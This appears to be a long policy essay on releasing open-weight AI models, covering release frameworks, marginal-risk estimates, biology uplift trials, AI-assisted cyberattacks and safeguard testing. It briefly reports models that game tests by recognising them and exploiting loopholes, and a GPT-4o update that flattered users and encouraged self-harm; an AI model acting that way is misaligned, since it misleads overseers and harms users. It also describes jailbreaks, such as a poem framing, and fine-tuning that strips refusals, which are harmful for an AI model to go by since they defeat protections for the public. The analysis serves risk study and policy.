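The signatories base much of their case on the history of open-source software. They write that in the 1980s its pioneers challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. Such software now supports most of the internet and runs in the US military. It showed that transparency "can be more secure than obscurity", and the signatories think the same may be true of AI.

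Suppose a web server crashes whenever it receives an address that is too long. A programmer can find the line of code that should check the length, see what is wrong and correct it. Other programmers can read the correction before accepting it. The project then publishes a new version, and machines that update automatically install it within days.

Suppose an open-weight model refuses to explain how to make a poison unless the user asks for the answer as a poem. No single number among its billions of weights causes this the way a faulty line of code causes a software bug. Researchers can show that the trick works, fine-tune the model against it and test whether it then works less often. But they can't read the new weights to confirm that they have removed the cause or that they haven't damaged something else. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models,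 write of large language models on the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Closed weights, including Anthropic's own, are no easier to read, so this difference weakens the comparison with software without strengthening the case for closed models.

One problem is that weights are not source code. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) compares source code to a complete blueprint and weights to the finished product. Landay calls releasing open weights "open distribution".

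Fixes are also harder to deploy, because nobody can make the users of an open-weight model install them. Many people run other outdated software too, but a company with an outdated web server mostly endangers itself and its customers, whereas an attacker with an old model endangers other people. Tse and colleagues note that even well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

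The signatories' point about single points of failure also applies to an open model, even if many companies run their own copies of it. Tse and colleagues warn that if thousands of products use the same few downloaded models, one unnoticed flaw can make many of them fail together.

### What outside researchers gain

The comparison holds up better for research. Michaelov and colleagues describe three obstacles to drawing scientific conclusions from a closed model. One of them works at EleutherAI, which signed the letter.

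- **Versions:** the provider may change the model or retire it. Both versions of GPT-3.5 from the prime-number test are gone, so nobody can repeat it.
- **Credit:** a chat product may combine a model with hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If it does well at arithmetic, a researcher can't tell whether the model or the calculator deserves the credit.
- **Missing information:** a chat product returns text, without the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. A doctor considering a suggested diagnosis would want to know those. Asking the model how sure it feels is no substitute, because its written answer need not match the probabilities it computed.

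What this means for a study depends on its aim.

| Aim of the study | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something at least once | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how well it does a task | Enough only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
| Compare it with another model | Enough only if the version stays fixed and researchers can separate the model from its filters and tools | Enough |
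| Explain its behaviour from its internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough; may also require training data or code |

Anthropic's staff can study the internal workings of its Claude models because they have the weights, which outsiders lack. When a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can do similar work and check what the developer's own researchers report.

Here the permanence of a release is an advantage, since other scientists can test the same model years later from a saved copy. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to keep a copy where the licence allows and to record their setup, because differences in hardware and software can still change the model's answers. A closed provider could solve part of the problem of repeating tests by guaranteeing access to exact old versions, but they knew of none that did.

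### The burden of proof

These benefits do not show that a particular model is safe to publish. Brooks argues that openness should be the default, so nobody should have to prove a model safe before publishing it. He says an estimate of risk involves the likelihood of a harm, its severity and how much confidence the estimate deserves. He considers that confidence too low to justify restrictions, and cites the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which found AI's effect on the balance between cyber attackers and defenders unclear.

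Brooks also points out that others besides a model's developer can prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can fix software, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control who gets them. Closed developers can more easily meet legal duties that assume a developer has control over users, so a rule written for everyone may discourage open releases. Brooks fears an economy in which workers and businesses "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". He would still restrict tools designed for illegal use.

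In August 2025, Brooks judged that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Eight months later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. His default might still be right for stronger models, but his assessment of the risk needs updating.

The burden-of-proof argument and the irreversibility argument both rest on the danger of irreversible mistakes. Seger and colleagues see publishing a dangerous model as such a mistake because the copies remain. Howard argues that a restrictive law would entrench the companies that already hold the best models, and that its effects "may turn out to be impossible to undo".

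Howard's fear adds a possible harm to the earlier calculation. Waiting now makes sense only if *p* × *q* × *H*, the expected harm it prevents, is greater than the benefit lost in the meantime plus *r* × *C*, where *r* is the chance that a temporary restriction becomes lasting control by a few companies and *C* is the harm that control would do. Nobody has good figures for *r* or *C*, so people who object to restrictions based on speculative harms are also relying on a speculative harm.

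National restrictions may also do little to prevent misuse, which would make *q* small. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if the United States abandoned open weights, the rest of the world would use Chinese ones. He accepts the usual safety objections to open weights, but wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying open-weight models that meet set standards of safety and performance. He also wants it to share better safeguards with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

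Requiring demonstrated harm before restricting open-weight models has a practical weakness, because released copies can't be recalled. A regulator can recall cars with faulty brakes after the first accidents, but by the time an open-weight model has contributed to a serious attack, people already have copies of it. Requiring developers to prove a model harmless before release is no better, because no general-purpose model could meet that standard.

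Pre-release tests can provide some evidence of danger before anyone gets hurt. If necessary, Brooks would accept a requirement that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations, share the findings with the American and British government bodies that test advanced models (CAISI and AISI), and document their reasons for releasing a model. Amodei wants tests to be mandatory. The decision is harder when the results are worrying but uncertain. Brooks's default would let the developer publish the weights, while the irreversibility argument supports waiting.

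## The case for deciding model by model

Publishing a model that translates Swahili is very different from publishing one that can break into a hospital's network. People who want to decide model by model think open weights are right for most models and wrong for a few, and that a developer should test each model to find out which kind it is. Amodei and Brooks come close to this view from opposite sides of the debate.

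A single rule would have to cover a wide range of models. CFG, a Brussels think tank, found that among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but models that differ that much in size are unlikely to be equally dangerous.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Testing can help show whether a model is that capable, but how much risk to tolerate is a value judgement. Tse and colleagues cite this passage in their November 2026 framework but leave out the limit to models too weak to be dangerous, which makes it sound like a conclusion about open weights in general.

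The report makes no specific policy recommendations. But to avoid catastrophic harm, it says, developers should not publish weights without evaluating the risks, and they need to run extra tests because users can remove the safeguards.

### Five steps to a decision

| Step | What someone has to decide | Who decides today |
|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold | How much dangerous ability is too much for a public download | Mostly the developer |
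| Test the model | What it can do once its refusals are gone | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Compare it | How much it adds to what people can already get | The developer |
| Release in stages | Who gets access next, and whether to continue | The developer |
| Monitor | Whether to change the plan for the next model | The developer and hosting sites |

The threshold should be set before the model is trained, because a developer that has already paid for a model has a reason to find its test results acceptable. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer of an open-weight model can't rely on filters and bans and has to consider what the most capable user could do with the weights. Few people can retrain a large model, but one professional team can remove its refusals and publish the result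 for everyone else.

Testing the model as released isn't enough. A model that refuses to write a cyberattack will fail a test of hacking skill even if it is able to write one. The American developer Thinking Machines dealt with this problem before publishing its Inkling models in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three rounds of tests. The company first ran its own, which covered weapons, hacking and other misuse. Four outside organisations then tested the models: Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests of dangerous abilities, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

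The altered copies performed about as well as existing open-weight models. Because people could already download models at least as strong, Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. The risk that a release adds to what already exists is called its marginal risk. Developers who judge a release this way avoid withholding a useful model over a danger that would exist anyway.

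But each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If ten successive releases each raise the risk of a serious attack by 3% over the previous level, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the risk rises 34% in total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this compounding, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. A developer could also compare its model with those people could download a year earlier.

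Under staged release, a developer hosts a model before publishing its weights, so it can learn from real use and still withdraw the model if a fault appears. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts that option with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, which is irreversible.

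Thinking Machines suggests releasing a model in stages. Defenders would get early access, and vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers. Vetted safety researchers could study its inner workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone decided whether to publish the weights. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through a product called Tinker, so it would earn money from some of these stages. It admits it hasn't worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should stop the process.

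Once the weights are public, monitoring becomes indirect. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar closed models, examining the altered copies people post on hosting sites, and embedding signals in a model so that investigators can trace models derived from it. Evidence from any of these methods might lead a developer to hold back its next model.

### The criteria in two frameworks

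CFG finished *Beyond the binary* in July 2025 and posted it as a paper in February 2026. CFG wants developers to open a model only when they have credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. Most models would probably still qualify for public download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank vets scientists before giving them health data. Others could work with it in a sandbox, a closed environment where they never handle the weights. CFG accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

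CFG wants government AI safety institutes to lead the work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. To show why this is needed, it points out that Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for weapons development, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. CFG concedes that those benchmarks don't measure the danger Anthropic was worried about, so the example is better evidence that procedures are inconsistent than that the two models are equally risky.

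Tse and colleagues give more detailed criteria and sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that someone has maliciously fine-tuned | Publishes the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take precautions | Releases in stages, or limits access to vetted users or its own servers |
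| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks | Suspends release and evaluates the model again |

To decide how openly to release a model, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to release openly now might become safe enough once DNA suppliers screen their orders properly or software companies fix flaws faster. But published weights are available in every country at once, including those with the weakest defences, so a developer can't rely on its home country's precautions alone.

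The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that outperforms them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one at the same level needs standard tests, and a much weaker one needs only a simplified evaluation.

CFG leaves others to set the thresholds. Tse and colleagues take their red lines from a companion framework and ask for a "holistic judgment" of the four factors, but give no formula for combining them. Two careful developers could put the same model in different zones, and a less careful one could put almost any model in the green zone.

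### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains that the model's hacking ability had developed "faster than we expected" during training. In Z.ai's own tests, the model was about as good as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, but worse at turning them into working attacks.

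Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai would start with selected launch partners and reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. The company had also added filters, monitoring and trained refusals. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying open weights. Concordia later wrote the three-zone framework with Z.ai.

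That framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of careful staging, with security partners evaluating the model before wider access followed. But the Chinese technology site DoNews reported that all subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use the model on the day it was announced, and that several outside coding platforms offered early access. Partners may have had it earlier, but the two-week delay applied to the weights, not to public use.

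Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. Under the licence, a company with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service, according to ifeng.

### What a two-week delay can do

Delaying a release gives the developer time to run tests while it can still change its mind, and gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the model. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, including some in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, Axios reported. If a maintainer fixes a flaw before the weights come out, and users install the fix, attackers can no longer use the new model to exploit it.

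Two weeks is a short time for that, because someone has to confirm each flaw and write and test a repair, and then thousands of organisations have to install it. A hospital that updates its systems every few months would gain little.

Z.ai wanted to use the delay to limit the model's usefulness for attacks while preserving its value for defense, DoNews reported. Doing both is difficult because attackers and defenders both start by finding the flaw. Z.ai also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or changed the model after publication. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* therefore calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary, unlike the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their models that are best at exploiting flaws.

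A delay also applies only to the model the developer holds back. According to the same article, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while those of GLM-5.3 were still due.

Outsiders have little basis for judging whether the two weeks made GLM-5.3 safer. Its model card lists scores on 16 benchmarks but no results from the safety work. Z.ai had also announced an approximate publication date before finishing its assessments, so it is hard to tell whether a bad result would have stopped the release. A delay would be more convincing if the developer said in advance which results would extend it and then published what it found.

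### American and European rules

In a 2024 report, the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The agency recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open-weight models and act as their abilities grew. President Biden had commissioned the report in a 2023 executive order that also set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. That July, CFG found no enforceable American framework specifically for open-weight models. By August 2026 the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them, Axios reported.

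The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, mainly technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. Kimi K3's more restrictive terms may not meet that standard.

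The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Developers of these models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect them against theft or tampering, whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Tse and colleagues note that someone who modifies a model can also become responsible for it under the Act if the changes significantly affect its abilities or risks.

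The European rules come close to deciding model by model, but they first filter models by the computing power used to train them. Regulators can check that figure without an agreed way to measure danger. However, the filter can miss a small model that is dangerous in one specialised area and impose extra duties on a large one that is fairly harmless.

### Changes that testers can't foresee

One objection to deciding model by model is that a developer tests a model once, while users can keep changing it for years. Tests can also understate what the original model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become better at recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them.

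GLM-5.3 shows how much later training can add to a model's abilities. Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published in June. Two months later, after additional training, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai used dozens of times more long practice tasks than before, so a lone criminal couldn't easily have done the same, but a government or a large company might have. Even a thorough test of GLM-5.2 in June might not have predicted the result.

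*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that testers assess the worst case by examining what a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. This is the best available approach, but it covers only the modifications that testers have the money and skill to try, so developers should leave a margin of safety. If the modified model performs far below the threshold, the developer can publish the model with some confidence that later improvements won't make it dangerous. If it comes close, the developer should treat it as having crossed the threshold. The right margin is still a guess, though GLM-5.3 suggests that it should be wide for hacking skills.

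### Developers in other countries

A second objection is that national rules don't bind foreign developers. If the United States required tests, a Chinese company could still publish a similar model without them, and Americans could download it. Voluntary standards have the same weakness. Within weeks of OpenAI releasing gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Transformer.

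This also undermines the comparison with existing models. Once one careless developer publishes a dangerous model, every other developer can argue that its own adds little risk. A policy that considers only marginal risk will tend to become as permissive as the least cautious company able to build a leading model.

National rules can still have some effect. The EU's duties apply to foreign companies that offer their models on the European market, although they would be hard to enforce against a company with little business there. Governments can also test foreign models. CAISI examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities when it came out. Such a test can't prevent a release, but governments can use the results to warn defenders and anticipate what the developer's next model might do.

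Deciding model by model also depends on cooperation. The Singapore Consensus calls the risks of open-weight models an "area of mutual interest", because the weights cross borders and no single developer can control them. China's national cybersecurity standards committee has asked developers and open-source communities to write shared rules and specify prohibited uses. Z.ai's delay suggests that Chinese companies may take such precautions without an American law. But that was one company's choice, and a competitor could publish sooner to gain customers.

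## How much harm open weights add

To estimate a model's marginal risk, a developer has to work out how much of the harm people might do with it would happen anyway, since criminals already have search engines, ordinary hacking tools and other AI models.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for doing this. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. The steps are easiest to follow with one threat in mind, such as fraudulent emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords:

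1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone fraudster and a foreign intelligence service would use a model differently.
2. Work out how much of this harm happens without open models. Fraudsters were sending such emails long before these models existed.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. If filters catch an AI-written email as easily as a human one, the model may add little.
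5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever it does add. An email provider might use the same model to build a better filter.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different harms against these steps and found six incomplete, including the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues. They note that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show by itself that open models add risk. They also admit that their method covers only known risks and doesn't weigh them against the benefits of a release. The irreversibility argument is partly about harms that nobody has foreseen, so a low estimate of marginal risk doesn't fully answer it.

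### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose 1,000 people each try to break into a small company's network, and each has one kind of help. The numbers here are invented.

| Help available | Successful break-ins per 1,000 attempts (invented) |
|---|---|
| Web search | 20 |
| A closed model with its safeguards | 30 |
| An older open-weight model without its refusals | 45 |
| A new open-weight model without its refusals | 50 |

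With the new model, 50 people succeed in breaking in, compared with 20 using web search, so a critic can truthfully say that it adds 30 break-ins. Its developer can also truthfully say that it adds five, because 45 would have succeeded with the older open model. The effect of publishing the weights instead of selling access is the difference between the new model and the closed one, which is 20 break-ins.

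That last figure depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If attackers could bypass them often enough to succeed 48 times in 1,000, publishing the weights would add only two break-ins. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are inherently safer, and want analysts to examine how often closed models' safeguards fail.

The table also holds the number of attempts fixed. If a free model made attacks cheap enough that people tried 5,000 times instead of 1,000, the same 5% success rate would produce 250 break-ins. A researcher who measured only the success rate would miss the increase.

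### Sexual images of real people

The clearest evidence of added harm concerns image generators. People have long used Photoshop to make sexual images of others without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2020 report on a bot on the messaging service Telegram that had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. They concluded that open image models had made this problem worse and posed "considerable marginal risk at present".

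Their conclusion holds whether open models are compared with Photoshop or with closed image generators. Photoshop takes skill, but once someone has fine-tuned an image model to depict a particular person, people with no expertise can use it. The developer of a closed image generator can block such requests, whereas users of an open one can easily get around its guardrails. Many open models run on a laptop or even a phone, so often no outside host can notice the abuse. Kapoor and colleagues point to several incidents that caused "clear, demonstrated harm". They also warn that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse may overwhelm the police.

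Image abuse is easier to trace to a model than most other harms because the model's output is itself harmful. In a cyberattack or a biological attack, someone still has to break into a network or grow a virus after using the model.

Kapoor and colleagues call their February 2024 analysis preliminary. They don't estimate how many of the images came from open models, and their comparison with closed generators assumes that the companies running them enforce their own rules. They also say little about text models such as Kimi K3.

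Withholding the next image model would also do little for the victims of models already in circulation. Kapoor and colleagues think it is generally too late to stop the underlying models from spreading. They favour cracking down on versions that people have tailored for abuse and on the sites that distribute the images.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

In the same paper, Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk as low for one part of hacking, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, and the researchers knew of no evidence that any attacker had successfully used an open model for it. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

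By autumn 2026 attackers were using open models. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It attributed the rise to hacking frameworks becoming widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks let an AI model carry out an attack largely by itself, though their developers originally meant them for testing an organisation's own defences. The resellers sell illicit access to models that run on someone else's servers. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

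The statement is good evidence that attackers now use open models in real attacks. It is much weaker evidence of how many attacks these models add, because the agency, as Martin quotes it, doesn't say what share of attackers used open models rather than buying resold access. If most bought access, the main lesson would be that closed developers need to check their customers better. Attackers who lost one source could also switch to the other, so removing open models would prevent fewer attacks than they currently assist.

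The timing of the attacks doesn't show whether open weights contributed to them. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's in late August. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had warned in August that the next open models would speed up attacks. A rise in attacks from September fits that warning, but it would also fit the spread of a popular new framework that worked with models attackers already had. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would need to know which model attackers used in each incident. Knowing whether attacks fell when a reseller shut down would also help.

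The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the tools, though fast, thorough and cheap, gave the typical attacker no new capability. It said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency similarly says AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, while leaving their goals much the same.

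This resembles the invented case in which attempts rise from 1,000 to 5,000. A developer that tests only whether its model gives attackers new abilities might find almost no marginal risk, even if the model later helps them break into many more organisations.

### What the biology trials measured

For biological weapons, most of the evidence comes from experiments called uplift trials. Researchers usually give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well each group does at tasks that someone making a weapon would face.

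The first trials found little evidence that language models would help an attacker. The research organisation RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from the summer of 2023. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report a p-value of 0.64 for the difference in how workable the plans were. This means that if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues report that an early OpenAI study also found no significant improvement over the internet in access to the necessary information, and add that information might not be the main obstacle. Both studies tested models that are now far out of date.

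Two later trials, both published in February 2026, gave very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, from multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods to design tasks that took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outperformed experts working without it on three of the four sets with expert scores. The results for the written and multiple-choice questions come from only ten of the 57 participants.

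*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, who had little or no experience, attempted tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a common laboratory virus as a stand-in. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of those 77 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

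In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The laboratory trial doesn't rule out an effect from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success, but a much larger average effect is unlikely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over the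 design.

Much of the difference between the two trials probably comes from the gap between knowing what to do and being able to do it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the same pattern in the wider evidence, with large gains in information but low and uncertain gains over the whole process of making and using a weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions against comparing written and laboratory results directly. Trials on novices also can't measure how much organised groups would gain. The same paper notes that these groups can pool skills and equipment, so they may get more practical use out of the same information than a lone novice.

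Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran the largest of these studies. Their 527 participants needed some basic scientific education, except in the nuclear part of the study. Participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks with a pre-release model or with ordinary internet search, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted the model's help as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people writing a new plan and for people revising an old one. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts had to estimate whether they would work.

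Amazon then updated its content filter and trained the model not to give the kinds of radiological help the study had identified. After these changes, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't rely on either fix, because users could undo both.

All these trials measure what AI adds compared with the internet. None compares an open model with a closed one, so they don't measure what publishing the weights adds. The laboratory trial comes closest to testing an open model, because its closed models ran without their safety filters. Its results suggest that an open model as capable as the best closed ones of mid-2025 would have given most novices only modest practical help. Today's open models are considerably stronger, and finding out whether that still holds would require repeating the trial with them.

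### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as a well-equipped attacker could, because it couldn't wait for trials like these. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, assumed that the attacker had skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

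The researchers first rewarded the larger of the two gpt-oss models for answering unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. To make it as capable as possible in biology, they then trained it on biology problems with a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which the player breaks into a program or cracks a code to find a hidden piece of text.

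They then compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. It was generally more capable in biology than the three open-weight models. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored three to five points higher than R1 with a browser.

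The hacking results were less worrying. The altered model scored below o3, and neither model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. The extra training helped little, partly because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two main questions in the company's decision to release gpt-oss. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to a "High" level of ability, which in biology means giving novices enough help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored at or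 near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add some biological risk, but judged the amount small.

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for harm but not its rivals', so it probably underestimated what people could already do with the other open models and overstated what gpt-oss added. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might have found better training data or built better tools around the model than OpenAI did. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the final decision about its own product.

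### A baseline that moves

Wallace and colleagues warned against judging each release only against earlier ones, because a series of open releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single large jump. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes this compounding problem.

Fourteen months later, another developer included gpt-oss in its baseline. Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, its first open model, on 16 October 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam's biological abilities with those of 12 other open models, including gpt-oss, Inkling, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks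 and loss of control. To receive that rating, a model must not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or expand the threat beyond that from comparable open-weight models.

On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 models. All 13 beat the expert biologists' reference score of 31%. Four other open models scored at least 60%, so Beam added very little to what people could already download. But comparing Beam with other models can't show whether the whole group has become too dangerous.

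Reflection AI also ran a small uplift trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3, an open model. Twenty people without a science background, ten using each model, had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The Kimi K3 group had a higher average score, 6.6 against 0.4, but one person earned about 85% of its points, and the difference was not statistically significant. No group worked without AI, so the trial couldn't measure how much either model helped, although the zeros suggest that most novices made little progress with either one.

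Meta released a larger open model, Muse Spark Open, the day before Beam came out, so the baseline had changed again. Reflection AI's biology comparison doesn't include Muse Spark Open.

A developer can reduce this problem by also testing its model against a fixed limit, as OpenAI did with its "High" threshold. This test would reveal a gradual build-up of risk that comparisons with the latest models miss, but the limit will keep a dangerous model from attackers only if the first developer to reach it applies it.

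## Whether safeguards hold on open and closed models

The added harm from open weights depends partly on how well closed models' safeguards work. Developers of closed models argue that their safeguards work and that those on open models don't. Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that open models' safeguards are weak, but they also show that closed models' safeguards range from strong to nearly useless.

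### Why trained refusals come undone

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, from trillions of words of text. Developers usually teach it to refuse dangerous questions in a later stage, with far fewer examples. This leaves most of the knowledge needed to answer those questions in place, which is why fine-tuning can undo the refusals. The developer can't block fine-tuning of the weights without also stopping users from teaching the model something harmless. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

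Filters and bans work only on a server the developer controls, so the trained refusals are the only protection Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3 that comes with the download.

Jailbreaks work through the wording of a request, without changing the weights, so they threaten closed models too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at AISI, the British government's testing body, reported that every leading model was still vulnerable to them, though open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Within six months, some models had gone from holding out for ten minutes to holding out for seven hours. A model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted, so Davies credits the gains to engineering work. A developer that doesn't do this work can sell a very capable model with poor safeguards.

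### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic published a study of the hacking skills and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a month after the model's weights came out. The study compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The main test, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

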